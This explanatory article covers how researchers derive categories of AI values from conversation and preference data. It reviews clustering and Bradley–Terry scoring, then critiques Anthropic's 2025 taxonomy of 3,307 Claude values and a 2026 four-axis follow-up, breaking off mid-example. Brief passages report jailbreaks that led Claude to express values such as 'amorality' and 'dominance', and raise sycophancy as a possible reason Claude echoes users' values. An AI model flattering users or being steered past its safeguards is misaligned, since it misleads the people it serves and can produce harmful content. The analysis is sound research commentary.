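# Deriving categories of values and preferences from AI conversations and feedback data

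## Value categories from data: the terms and tools

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give advice on jobs, illness, politics and family quarrels. That advice rests on values, and describing those values requires categories. Some researchers take existing categories from psychology or from a developer's policy. Others derive them from data on what the models write to users and which responses people choose. Working from data could reveal categories that nobody had thought of. But researchers still choose the data, the tools and the names, so the categories may only reflect the ideas they started with.

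### One reply, two lists

Suppose a user with a permanent job in local government asks a chatbot whether to take a job at a start-up. The start-up has offered her better pay and more interesting work, but it may run out of money within a year, and its office is three hours from her parents, who need help. The chatbot suggests that she ask how long the start-up's funds will last, write down what each job would teach her, and work out who would look after her parents. It adds that the decision is hers.

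A researcher could describe the values in this reply using a fixed list. In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines ten, among them security (safety and stability), benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) and self-direction (independent thought and action, including choosing and exploring). The researcher could instead ask a reader to name the reply's values in their own words, then build a list from many such labels.

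| Advice in the reply | From Schwartz's ten | In a reader's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Ask how long the funds will last | security | financial prudence, informed decision-making |
| Write down what each job would teach | self-direction, or perhaps achievement | professional growth |
| Work out who would help the parents | benevolence | family responsibility |
| The decision is hers | self-direction | personal agency |

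With Schwartz's ten values, the researcher can compare the chatbot with the many thousands of people who have answered Schwartz's surveys, but learning and deciding for oneself may fall into the same category. The free labels keep them separate, though a second reader could easily have chosen different words. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), the study behind Anthropic's taxonomy of 3,307 values in Claude conversations, gives a similar example. A user complains that their role at work does not suit them. A reply that suggests reshaping the role expresses "personal agency", while one that suggests using the situation to build new skills expresses "professional growth".

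### Values, preferences and taxonomies

A value is a consideration about what is good or what ought to be done that appears to guide a response or a choice. The definition includes "appears" because Huang and colleagues judge values from patterns in what a model writes and make no claim about what the model is like inside. Psychologists usually use a narrower definition. Schwartz's *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994) defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance, and serve as guiding principles in the life of a person or group. Security and independence are values under this definition, but thirst and a liking for blue ties are not.

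A preference is a ranking of one thing above another. If someone picks response A over response B, the data records the choice but not the reason, which might be that A respected the user's independence or that it was shorter. Values therefore have to be inferred from preferences, and methods differ in how they do this.

A taxonomy is a set of named categories, often arranged in levels from specific to general. For example, "professional growth" might fall under "personal development", which might fall under "personal values". Researchers work top-down when they choose categories based on theory or policy before examining the data, and bottom-up when they derive them from the data.

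*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) is a recent top-down study. The investigators put survey-style items to 106 models, in about 31.8 million queries, and converted every answer into a position on Schwartz's ten dimensions, so the result had to be ten numbers regardless of the answers. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) worked bottom-up, naming the values at stake in dilemmas posted on Reddit and then grouping the names. They object that many real cases fit ready-made taxonomies badly or not at all. In the career dilemmas, they found that security often conflicted with growth and self-actualization, roughly as it does for the woman with the start-up offer.

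### The lists that came first

The psychologist Milton Rokeach published a survey of 36 values in 1973. Half were end states, such as world peace, and half were ways of behaving, such as being honest. People ranked the values within each half by how important they were as guides to their own lives. Rokeach had no theory to derive the 36 values from. According to Schwartz, he collected a vast number of candidates from the literature, interviews in Michigan and words for personality traits, then cut them down to a set that overlapped as little as possible.

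Schwartz did start from a theory. People have biological needs, they must coordinate with one another, and their groups must survive; Schwartz reasoned from these three requirements to ten types of value:

- self-direction, stimulation and hedonism
- achievement and power
- security, conformity and tradition
- benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature)

The ten values form a circle in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. Pursuing one's own success, for instance, tends to get in the way of helping others. Schwartz presented the list in *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992) with evidence from 20 countries. By 1994 the evidence covered 25,863 respondents in 44 countries, mostly school teachers and university students.

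So the best-known fixed lists in psychology owe a good deal to data. Schwartz even allowed for values that the theory had missed. Researchers in 18 countries added local items to the survey, and Schwartz reports that the analyses revealed no eleventh basic value. The added items had been assigned to the ten values in advance, and they correlated with those values as expected. Schwartz wrote of the division into ten in 1992 that "Our theory-based partitioning of the space is arbitrary", because motives shade into one another around the circle. Twenty years later, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divided the same circle into 19 values and tested the result on 6,059 people in ten countries. They split self-direction, for example, into autonomy of thought and autonomy of action. They told other researchers to use 19 values, ten, four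 or even two, depending on their purpose.

AI developers have made lists too. The most familiar is "helpful, honest, and harmless", which researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They chose these words because they were simple and memorable and seemed to cover most of what they wanted from an AI, and they warned that the three criteria would sometimes conflict. The list was meant to specify a product, not to describe human values. Nearly any sensible reply to the job question would meet all three criteria, so they wouldn't distinguish between replies that weigh the parents and the career quite differently.

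Top-down and bottom-up approaches thus differ in degree, and some researchers deliberately mix them. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), a study of cultural values, took broad topics such as "Family and Kinship" from social theory and existing surveys, then refined the taxonomy using a pool of actual questions.

### Three kinds of data

Conversations are the most direct material because they show how a model replied to a real person's request. They also include situations that no survey designer would have thought to write down, but they rarely show what the user would have thought of a different reply.

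A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one an annotator (a person who judges responses) preferred. Anthropic's researchers collected such pairs for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and many later studies reuse them. Inverse Constitutional AI, for one, extracts written principles from preference pairs. But these early data have no demographic labels, as *MixDPO* (2026) points out, so a disagreement between old and young annotators, for example, would look like noise.

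Other datasets record who made each choice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) includes demographic details for its 1,500 participants, compared with the 28 participants its compilers count in Anthropic's 2022 study. Zhang, Milli and colleagues released Community Alignment with *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). It contains 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The two datasets record choices differently, as *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) explains. PRISM's participants score each response from 1 to 100, so four responses with different scores yield six ordered pairs. In Community Alignment, an annotator picks the best of four responses, which yields three ordered pairs but doesn't show how the other three responses compare with each other.

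People can only choose among the responses they are shown. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters with 60 everyday prompts, using two dimensions of values from international surveys: traditional against secular-rational, and survival (economic and physical security) against self-expression. They first sampled four responses at a time from a model in the usual way. On average across 21 models, only 15% of the sets contained a response that leaned traditional, and 30% contained one that leaned towards survival. When they asked a model to write four responses with diverse values in one go, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. If all the replies to the job question encourage the user to choose the start-up, adding more annotators will not reveal that some people would have told her to stay near her parents.

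### From text to categories

Grouping thousands of labels by hand is slow, so researchers first convert each label into an embedding, a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a text. A neural network trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings produces the embedding. "Job security" and "stable income" should end up close together, and "ambition" further away.

Clustering then groups items by closeness, usually with k-means. The investigator sets the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres, assigns each item to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its items, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. For example, four labels might lie on a line, with "job security" at 1, "stable income" at 2, "learning" at 6 and "ambition" at 9. With k = 2, the groups are {1, 2} and {6, 9}, which one might call security and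 growth. With k = 3, the result can depend on where the centres start. Starting at 1, 6 and 9 puts "learning" and "ambition" in separate categories, while starting at 1, 2 and 9 keeps them together and separates "job security" from "stable income". Researchers commonly run the algorithm from several starts and keep the tightest grouping, which here is the one that separates "learning" from "ambition". Repeating the procedure on the groups gives the higher levels of a taxonomy.

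Dimensionality reduction also simplifies the data, but it gives each item a position on a few scales, whereas clustering assigns each item to one group. If people who rate obedience highly also tend to rate politeness highly, a single number can represent both ratings with little loss of information. Factor analysis looks for such shared patterns. Multidimensional scaling draws a map that places related items close together. Schwartz and colleagues examined such maps from 344 samples in 83 countries when looking for places to split the ten values. Neither method names what it finds, so someone has to look at the items at each end of a scale and decide that it runs from, say, "survival" to "self-expression".

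In most recent work, researchers give a language model a conversation and instruct it to name the values in it, and often to name the clusters afterwards. This makes very large samples practical but introduces a new source of error. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) redid 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the strongest models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and the small models did so for half. Those models are now old, and better ones made fewer errors, but accuracy alone did not remove the problem. A researcher who chose the model and prompt wording that gave the most convenient answer could have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed.

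For preference pairs the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score r and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probability. In practice, investigators know the choices and look for the scores that make those choices most probable. If 73 annotators out of 100 pick A, the best-fitting gap is ln(73/27), or about 1. A reward model is fitted in the same way to many preference pairs, and learns to score responses it has never seen.

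The same gap of 1 fits both a hundred people who each lean mildly towards A and a hundred people of whom 73 would always pick A and 27 would always pick B, so a single score cannot distinguish the two groups. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) objects to the standard approach for this reason, disputing that one reward signal can meaningfully combine many people's preferences.

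### Where designers can leave a mark

Designer bias is an effect on the categories that comes from the investigators' choices rather than from the people or models they study. It is closely related to what Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, call design bias, where a researcher's choices of source, language or annotators make a dataset or model work better for some populations than for others. They distinguish this from social bias, which already exists in society. Their measurements suggest the effect can be large. Volunteers around the world re-judged 300 examples from a dataset about socially acceptable behaviour. The original labels correlated at 0.76 with the judgments of people from English-speaking countries, and at 0.54 with those of people from African and Islamic countries.

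In the making of value categories, designer bias has six ways in:

1. The sample. The conversations, people and candidate responses that investigators include set a limit on what they can find. When the researchers behind *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) filtered several preference datasets for responses to users' claims, Anthropic's 2022 data turned out to be mostly about facts, while Community Alignment had more on morals, relationships and how people see themselves.
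2. The definition of a value. A broad definition lets in "clarity" and "thoroughness". One that asks for guiding principles in a person's life would probably keep both out.
3. The labelling model. It has habits of its own, picked up in training, and the investigators write its instructions.
4. The number of categories, which k-means cannot choose for itself.
5. Their names. A cluster that holds "job security" and "stable income" could go by "security", "prudence" or "fear of risk", and readers would take away something different each time.
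6. The validation. Investigators can show people a finished label and ask whether it is reasonable, or they can ask people to name the value without seeing the label. The first check is much easier to pass: for the woman with the start-up offer, "personal agency" and "professional growth" would both get through.

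## Anthropic's 2025 taxonomy of 3,307 values in Claude conversations

*Values in the Wild* takes its categories from hundreds of thousands of real conversations. Anthropic released the paper in April 2025, and the COLM conference published a revised version later that year. Huang and colleagues doubted that they could learn much about an AI assistant from tests built for people. They argued, for example, that a language model's score for "valuing hedonism" on Schwartz's scale is unlikely to mean much. So they had Claude name the values in its replies in its own words, then sorted the names into categories. Much of the doubt about the results comes from having Claude label its own replies.

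### Which conversations counted

The initial sample was 700,000 conversations from the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai between 18 and 25 February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the replies in 91% of them, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus wrote the rest. Many of these conversations called for few value judgements, so Huang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku to sort them by how much subjective judgement they required.

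| Level | Examples given to the model | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purely objective | the capital of France; whether a database query is valid | no |
| 2. Mostly objective | the symptoms of diabetes; debugging a function | no |
| 3. Mostly subjective | a two-week trip to Italy; how to design an application | yes |
| 4. Purely subjective | whether to become a vegetarian; whether to change careers | yes |

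Levels 3 and 4 contained 308,210 conversations, or 44% of the sample. The conversation with the woman who had the start-up offer would easily have been included, since her question is almost the same as one of the examples.

The division between subjective and objective conversations is less natural than it looks. Anyone answering a question about the symptoms of diabetes has to decide how much to alarm the reader and how firmly to recommend a doctor, yet the filter treats the topic as objective. It counts software design as subjective, although Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such discussions often involve technical preferences rather than deeper values. They illustrate their procedure with a conversation from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, in which a user wants shorter product titles for plastic chillies and fake puddings. The filter kept this conversation, and the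 labelling model assigned the replies the values "helpfulness", "efficiency", "clarity" and "practical competence". If the sample contains many conversations like this one, it leans towards practical virtues before any values are labelled.

### How Claude named the values

Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the conversations that remained. It had no list to choose from. Huang and colleagues told it to look for four things in the assistant's messages:

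1. support for values that the user already holds, and help in acting on them
2. values that show in the assistant's own choices and framing, especially where it had some freedom
3. considerations that the user had not raised
4. requests that the assistant redirected or reframed, and the values behind doing so

The model wrote two or three sentences of reasoning, followed by either a list of labels, each one to four words long, or "none". For the start-up reply, it might list "family responsibility" because the reply responds to the worry the user raised about her parents, "professional growth" because the reply mentions learning, which she hadn't, and "personal agency" because the reply leaves the decision to her.

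To protect users' privacy, the researchers applied a much stricter rule to them, counting only values they stated outright. Suppose someone choosing between a resort and a modest campground for a family reunion says that everyone should come so that the family grows closer. The model should record "family bonds" but not "economic inclusivity", even though the user has mentioned the difference in cost.

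The two rules produced very different counts. Claude received an average of 4.0 value labels per conversation, and only 1.4% of conversations had none for Claude. Users received an average of 1.48, and 54.9% of conversations had none for them. Huang and colleagues attribute this gap to the rules. They are less careful when they attribute the concentration of Claude's values and the diversity of users' values to Claude's constant role as an assistant. Claude's "helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of conversations, while the most common user value, "authenticity", appeared in 3.8%. But the rule for users ignores values they only imply, which would keep their figures low in any case.

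The researchers also tried a strict rule under which the labelling model counted only what Claude explicitly said about its beliefs, preferences or intentions, and ignored the politeness and professionalism expected of any assistant.

| Value | Conversations where Claude shows or states it | Conversations where Claude states it |
|---|---|---|
| helpfulness | 23.4% | 2.5% |
| professionalism | 22.9% | 0.9% |
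| transparency | 17.4% | 3.7% |
| clarity | 16.6% | 3.1% |
| thoroughness | 14.3% | 4.0% |

The conversations and the labelling model stayed the same, but helpfulness fell by nine-tenths and dropped from first place to fifth, behind "intellectual honesty" (2.6%). Huang and colleagues had considered leaving ordinary service values out of the main analysis too. They kept them because these values make up a large part of what Claude expresses, and leaving them out would give an incomplete picture. That is reasonable, but the top of the ranking depends heavily on which values are counted.

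### What Clio keeps out

The researchers studied the sample through Clio, Anthropic's tool for analyzing how people use Claude, and did not read the conversations themselves. Clio has a model extract some attribute of each conversation, such as its topic or the values in it, groups similar results, and shows the analyst only the groups. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe four layers of privacy protection in *Clio*. The model that reads a conversation must omit private details. Clio then discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The model that names the remaining groups must also omit private details, and a last model removes any group whose description still contains some. In a test on 5,000 conversations, private information appeared in about 10% of the raw texts, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the group descriptions.

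Tamkin and colleagues warn that this protection prevents Clio from finding rare patterns, however important they may be. In the values study, Huang and colleagues dropped anything that appeared in "only one or a few conversations", but did not give an exact cut-off. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of how private information could leak from Clio, gives a group of fewer than 50 chats as an example of what Clio would remove. The cut-off for values was probably lower, because the taxonomy includes values with a frequency of about 0.01%. If that is a share of conversations, it equals roughly 31 conversations.

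Because the labels are free text, a cut-off can also remove common ideas that are worded in different ways. For example, three replies about ageing parents might receive the labels "duty to elderly parents", "care for ageing relatives" and "filial responsibility". Each label might fall below the cut-off even though the idea is common, whereas "helpfulness" would pass it. The list therefore probably favours values that have a short, standard name in English.

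Clio also returns totals rather than individual records, so the researchers could relate only two attributes at a time, such as Claude's values and tasks, or Claude's values and users' values. To study how often Claude repeats a user's values in different types of response, they had to draw a second sample of 1.5 million conversations and split it by response type before comparing values.

### From 3,307 labels to five categories

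What came out of Clio was a list of 3,307 different labels for Claude and 2,483 for users. To organise Claude's labels, Huang and colleagues used a version of Clio's hierarchy algorithm. They chose two numbers in advance: four levels, with the labels themselves as the lowest, and five categories at the top. The algorithm sets a target for the levels in between by shrinking the list by the same factor each time:

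n_l / n_(l−1) = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

Here n_l is the number of categories at a given level and n_(l−1) is the number at the level below it. The hierarchy starts with n_base labels, ends with n_top categories, and has L levels. With 3,307 labels, five top categories and four levels, the factor is (5/3,307)^(1/3), or about 0.115. The target numbers of categories for the three levels above the labels are therefore about 380, about 44, and 5.

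Each step up the hierarchy has four phases:

1. The algorithm converts every item into an embedding and uses k-means to split the items into neighbourhoods. In Clio a neighbourhood has about 40 items, which would make some 80 neighbourhoods here. A language model reads each neighbourhood, along with a few items from just outside it, and proposes broader categories.
2. Claude 3.5 Haiku compares the proposals from all the neighbourhoods and merges those that overlap.
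3. A model places each item in the category that fits it best. The algorithm shuffles the list of categories so that their order does not influence the choice.
4. A model writes a new name and description for each category, based on what ended up in it.

The actual numbers were 266, 26 and 5, so the model merged more than the formula specified. The Clio prompts that Tamkin and colleagues published let the model return between half and one and a half times the target number of categories, which here would be 190 to 570 at the first step and about 22 to 65 at the second.

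K-means only divides the list of values into portions that a language model can read at once. The model then proposes the categories, decides which of them are duplicates and assigns each value to one. Tamkin and colleagues tried standard clustering algorithms for the upper levels and judged the results worse than Claude's. Their prompts also contain a slight preference for categories that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which makes sense in a tool for finding misuse. Huang and colleagues do not print their prompts for this stage, so it is hard to know whether that preference affected their categories.

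After the algorithm finished, the researchers reviewed every cluster by hand and rewrote names and descriptions they found unclear, wordy or inaccurate. They don't say how many they changed.

The number of categories, five, came from a setting and is not evidence about Claude, though this doesn't make the categories themselves arbitrary. If the setting had been eight, the same labels would have produced about eight categories, and readers might now think of creative values, for example, as a basic type.

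There is some evidence that the algorithm sorts well. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial chats on 20 known topics, and Clio put 94% of them under the right topic. They gave Clio the 20 topics, so the test measured how well it sorts chats, not how well it creates categories. When Clio had to create its own categories, most were sensible, but it put many of the chats on geopolitics in a group about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. The chats had known topics to check the results against, whereas nobody has a set of correct answers for the values in a reply.

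### What the categories contain

| Category | Share of all value labels | Typical concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | efficiency, quality, good use of resources |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | analysis, logical consistency, learning |
| Social | 21.4% | respect, community welfare, cultural diversity |
| Protective | 13.9% | safety, security, care for vulnerable people |
| Personal | 11.1% | authenticity, autonomy, personal growth |

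The five most common values are helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness. Together they make up nearly 24% of all value labels, or about 95 of the roughly 400 labels in every 100 conversations. They are also among the values that vary least from task to task. Three-quarters of the 3,307 values each have a frequency below 0.04%, including "filial piety", "national security" and "architectural clarity".

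Huang and colleagues report that every value in Schwartz's and Rokeach's older lists seems to have an equivalent in their data-derived taxonomy. Schwartz's stimulation, for example, corresponds to "intellectual curiosity and exploration" and "playfulness and humor", among others. The new values are mostly practical and epistemic ones, such as "strategic thinking" and "logical coherence", which few frameworks of human values include. But they are new partly because Huang and colleagues define a value much more broadly than Schwartz does.

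The lower levels are better evidence for the method. The taxonomy has separate entries for "personal autonomy", "team autonomy", "patient autonomy" and "learner autonomy". Under Schwartz's ten values, all four would probably count as self-direction, which would hide the fact that autonomy raises different questions in a hospital than in a classroom. Huang and colleagues also released the whole list with the frequency of each value, so others could build on it. One later dataset of test questions covers 3,302 values based on that list, according to *brief explorations in llm value rankings*.

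### Values that go with particular tasks

Claude expresses helpfulness in all kinds of conversations, so a simple count would put it near the top for almost every task. To find the values that are unusually common in a task, Huang and colleagues compared each value's count in that task with the count expected if values and tasks were unrelated.

Take some invented numbers. Out of 100,000 value labels, 500 are "healthy boundaries", and 2,000 come from conversations about relationships. If there were no connection, the relationship conversations would contain 500 × 2,000 / 100,000 = 10 cases of "healthy boundaries". Suppose they contain 60. The adjusted residual turns the difference into a standard score:

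r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − p_row) × (1 − p_col))

O is the observed count and E is the expected count. p_row is the share of all labels that are "healthy boundaries", here 0.005, and p_col is the share that come from relationship conversations, here 0.02. So r = 50 / √(10 × 0.995 × 0.98), or about 16. The researchers treated a residual as significant above 4.33. They set the threshold that high because they tested 3,307 values for each task, and at a lower threshold a few would have looked unusual by chance.

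Many links were well above this threshold. Claude disproportionately expressed "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" when giving relationship advice, "human agency" when discussing technology ethics, and "historical accuracy" when analyzing controversial events. When users asked for marketing copy for beauty products, it disproportionately expressed "expertise", "safety first" and "ethical marketing".

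These results are plausible, but the size of a residual grows with the amount of data. With ten times as many labels in the same proportions, the invented example would give a residual of about 51, even though the value and the task would be no more closely linked. Huang and colleagues conclude that "historical accuracy" (24.55) has a stronger association with controversial history than "creative collaboration" (20.73) has with science fiction. The figures show that neither link is a coincidence, but not which is stronger.

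The labels for tasks and for values also come from the same transcripts, so some of the apparent sensitivity to context may come from how the labels are worded. A model labeling a discussion of history may well call a value "historical accuracy" when it would call the same care "accuracy" in a discussion of chemistry.

### Support, reframing and resistance

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also classified how Claude had responded to the user's values in each conversation:

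| Response | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% |
| Mild support | 14.5% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% |
| Reframing | 6.6% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% |
| No user values to respond to | 35.7% |

If one leaves out the last row, Claude supported the user's values in about two-thirds of the remaining conversations and strongly resisted them in about one in twenty. (The last row is much smaller than the 54.9% of conversations in which the stricter prompt found no user values. Here the model could count values that the user strongly implied.)

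Reframing means that Claude accepts the user's concern but offers another way of looking at it. It was most typical of conversations about mental health and relationships, where users expressed values such as "self-improvement" and Claude responded with values such as "emotional validation". Strong resistance was associated with users expressing "rule-breaking" or "moral nihilism", often in attempts to obtain harmful or explicit content. The prompt defines any refusal as strong resistance, so some of this pattern follows from the definition.

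Claude also stated its values more openly when it resisted. The labelling model found at least one explicit value in 91.4% of the conversations with strong resistance, compared with 36.9% of those where the user had expressed no values. Huang and colleagues suggest, in a summary on Anthropic's website, that resistance might bring out Claude's deepest values, much as a hard situation reveals a person's. The difference could also arise because refusing a request usually involves giving a reason, which isn't necessary when granting one.

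In conversations where the user expressed a value, Claude expressed the same value 20.1% of the time when it was supportive and 1.2% of the time when it strongly resisted the user. Repeating a user's values can be a sign of understanding or of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and Huang and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their data.

The figure for strong support is probably too high. During their checks, the researchers noticed that the labelling model often chose this category when a user had simply asked for a persuasive text, such as a social media post. The task was to argue the user's case, so doing it well looked like enthusiasm for the cause.

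In a separate sample, Claude 3 Opus strongly supported users in 43.8% of conversations and strongly resisted them in 9.5%, compared with 27.8% and 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Huang and colleagues call Opus more "values-laden" and say that the tendency persists within the same kind of task. This is true of support in creative writing, where the rate was 58.7% for Opus and 40.2% in the main sample, but not of resistance. Opus strongly resisted users in 7.9% of creative writing conversations, compared with 9.4% for the models in the main sample, and never did so in software work. Its higher overall rate of resistance may simply reflect that people used it more often to write papers and stories.

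### Values that Anthropic did not want

A few labels, such as "sexual exploitation", "dominance" and "amorality", look out of place in a description of Claude. These three each appeared in less than 0.16% of cases, and most such values appeared in about 0.01%. They clustered around particular tasks. Huang and colleagues think the most likely cause is jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, and they passed the suspicious cases to Anthropic's safety teams.

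This is an advantage of deriving the labels from the data. A researcher listing an assistant's values in advance has little reason to include "amorality", so a study with a fixed list would have had to put these conversations in another category or leave them out.

The explanation remains a guess, because the researchers saw groups of labels and not the conversations. They don't report how many cases were jailbreaks. Some may have been fiction, because a model labeling a story about a tyrant could attribute "dominance" to the assistant that wrote it.

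### Eighty conversations, six reviewers

To check accuracy, six people reviewed the values extracted from 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and they agreed with those values 98.8% of the time. The researchers didn't require an exact match, because two readers would seldom choose the same words. They told the reviewers to think of the values they would have named, then check that the model's list covered them and that the model hadn't inferred too much or too little in its reasoning.

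| What the reviewers checked | Agreement | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's values | 98.8% | ± 3.3 points |
| Users' values | 93.8% | ± 5.6 points |
| Type of response | 90.0% | ± 6.7 points |

With 80 conversations, 98.8% means that the reviewers objected to one. This good result makes it unlikely that the model often labelled values that weren't there. But the check was easier to pass than one in which reviewers list the values they find before seeing the model's list, which Huang and colleagues don't report doing.

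The researchers also did not test agreement between reviewers, which they list as a limitation. It is therefore unknown whether two people would have named similar values for the same conversation, or whether each would have accepted several quite different lists. The sample was also small and unusual, since it came from people who submitted feedback and may have been especially pleased or annoyed. At four labels per conversation, 80 conversations contain about 320 labels, so the reviewers saw less than a tenth of the 3,307 values.

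Reviewers checked 90 conversations and found that the subjectivity filter had classified 97.8% of them correctly. Huang and colleagues describe no comparable test of the hierarchy. The model and the researchers who edited its work decided, for example, whether "transparency" belongs with practical, epistemic or social values.

The reviewers had trouble deciding whether "religious devotion" is one of Claude's values when Claude writes a prayer at a user's request, a problem that better labelling would not solve. Huang and colleagues count it because the value guides the text, which fits their definition. They add that Claude's willingness to write the prayer implies some acceptance, since it refuses content it strongly disagrees with, but they concede that going along with a request differs from endorsing a view. This difference matters for the rankings because writing to order is a large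 part of what people use Claude for. Among users, too, "authenticity" came up most often in conversations about marketing copy, followed by fiction and career materials.

Another limitation is that all the labels are short English phrases, although the sample was not restricted to English. Huang and colleagues accept that this may underrepresent other cultures. In another of their WildChat examples, a user wants proof that currency trading is forbidden in Islam, and the assistant explains that scholars disagree, with reference to interest (*riba*) and uncertainty (*gharar*). The labels for the assistant's values are "epistemic humility", "religious respect", "neutrality" and "deference to expertise". They are fair, but they would fit a question about Catholic doctrine equally well. Huang and colleagues built their categories from observations partly to reduce cultural and ideological bias.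 This avoids the bias of a ready-made list, but bias can still enter when the labelling model puts what it finds into words.

### Claude as its own judge

Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Huang and colleagues compared their taxonomy with that aim. They matched "accessibility" and "user enablement" with helpfulness, "historical accuracy" and "epistemic humility" with honesty, and "patient wellbeing" and "child safety" with harmlessness. In April 2025 they wrote that this match helps establish that the system generally behaves as intended, but in the conference version they wrote only that it suggests this.

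The trouble is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote most of the replies and also named the values in them. Anthropic trained it to care about helpfulness, so it may be quick to see helpfulness in a text. The researchers raise this objection themselves and give three replies:

- Claude may understand the principles behind the assistant's behaviour better than another model would, which could make its labels more accurate.
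- The prompts do not say that the assistant is Claude, although the model could often tell.
- Careful prompts and the human checks should have limited the bias.

The first reply is partly convincing for subtle cases, but a model that shares the assistant's principles may also share its blind spots. The second is true of the prompts that extract values, but the prompt for the subjectivity filter names Claude. The human checks don't show whether the model uses "helpfulness" too freely, because a reviewer who reads a polite and useful answer will accept that label either way.

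The match is also loose because the three words are so broad. The researchers matched selected examples without reporting what share of the 3,307 values would fit. The instructions may also have favoured a match, since the first thing the labelling model had to look for was the assistant helping users achieve what they value.

ChatGPT wrote the replies in the two WildChat conversations, but Claude still found "helpfulness" in one and "epistemic humility" in the other, just as it does in conversations with Claude. Two examples are too few to settle what these labels reflect, but they show that the labels are not necessarily evidence of Anthropic's training. They may describe how almost any commercial chatbot behaves, or how Claude describes chatbots.

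Still, the labelling model did not assign the same virtues to every conversation. It assigned "helpfulness" to 24.0% of the conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 10.5% of those with Claude 3 Opus, and it used "amorality" when something had apparently gone wrong. Refusals are better evidence than any label, because a reader who had never heard of Anthropic's principles could recognise a refusal. So it is fair to conclude that Claude usually cooperated and that it refused some harmful requests. The labels' close fit with the three words adds little evidence beyond that.

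A stronger test would use another developer's model to label the same conversations, and use Claude to label other chatbots' replies. If Claude applied the "helpfulness" label equally often to every chatbot, but the other model applied it much less often, the label's frequency would probably be due to Claude's labelling. Huang and colleagues made neither comparison. Anthropic's 2026 follow-up, which reduces 339 broader values to four axes, also used Claude to label Claude's conversations.

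## Anthropic's 2026 study: four axes across models and languages

Comparing two versions of Claude on a list of 3,307 values means checking thousands of small differences in frequency, most of them for values that rarely come up. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (Huang, Durmus and others, 13 July 2026) compresses the list into four axes and uses them to compare three Claude models and 20 languages. Each axis is a number line with a group of values at either end, such as warmth at one end and rigor at the other. The researchers built the axes from data on which values tend to appear in the same conversation, which the 2025 categories did not use.

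### A checklist of 339 values

The researchers first merged values with similar meanings by hand, reducing the 3,307 values to 339.

They then sampled 309,815 conversations in which a user had given Claude a subjective task. The conversations came from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. They drew equally from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most-used languages on Claude.ai, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each of the 60 combinations. Dutch therefore counts as much as English in the averages, which describe this balanced sample rather than Claude's actual traffic.

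Finally, Sonnet 4.6 read every conversation and marked each of the 339 values as present or absent, for a total of about 105 million judgements. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

The checklist fixes one problem with the free labels of 2025, because three wordings of "duty to elderly parents" now count as one value. But it also makes the second study's labelling top-down. The list came from conversations with older models in February 2025, and those conversations weren't balanced by language. If Claude expresses a value in Indonesian that has no good match among the 339 English entries, the labelling model has to tick the nearest entry or leave the value out.

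### How co-occurrence makes an axis

Anthropic describes the next step as dimensionality reduction. An invented table shows how this produces an axis. Suppose six people ask whether to take the start-up job, and the labelling model checks each reply for five values.

| Reply | warmth | encouragement | rigor | accuracy | helpfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | – | – | yes | +2 |
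| 2 | yes | yes | – | – | yes | +2 |
| 3 | yes | – | – | yes | yes | 0 |
| 4 | – | yes | yes | – | yes | 0 |
| 5 | – | – | yes | yes | yes | −2 |
| 6 | – | – | yes | yes | yes | −2 |

Warmth and encouragement usually appear together, and so do rigor and accuracy. The score therefore adds 1 each for warmth and encouragement and subtracts 1 each for rigor and accuracy. Principal component analysis, a standard method of this kind, finds this formula from the data by choosing, among all weights of the same overall size, the ones that spread the replies out the most. The spread is the sum of the squared scores, here 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 16.

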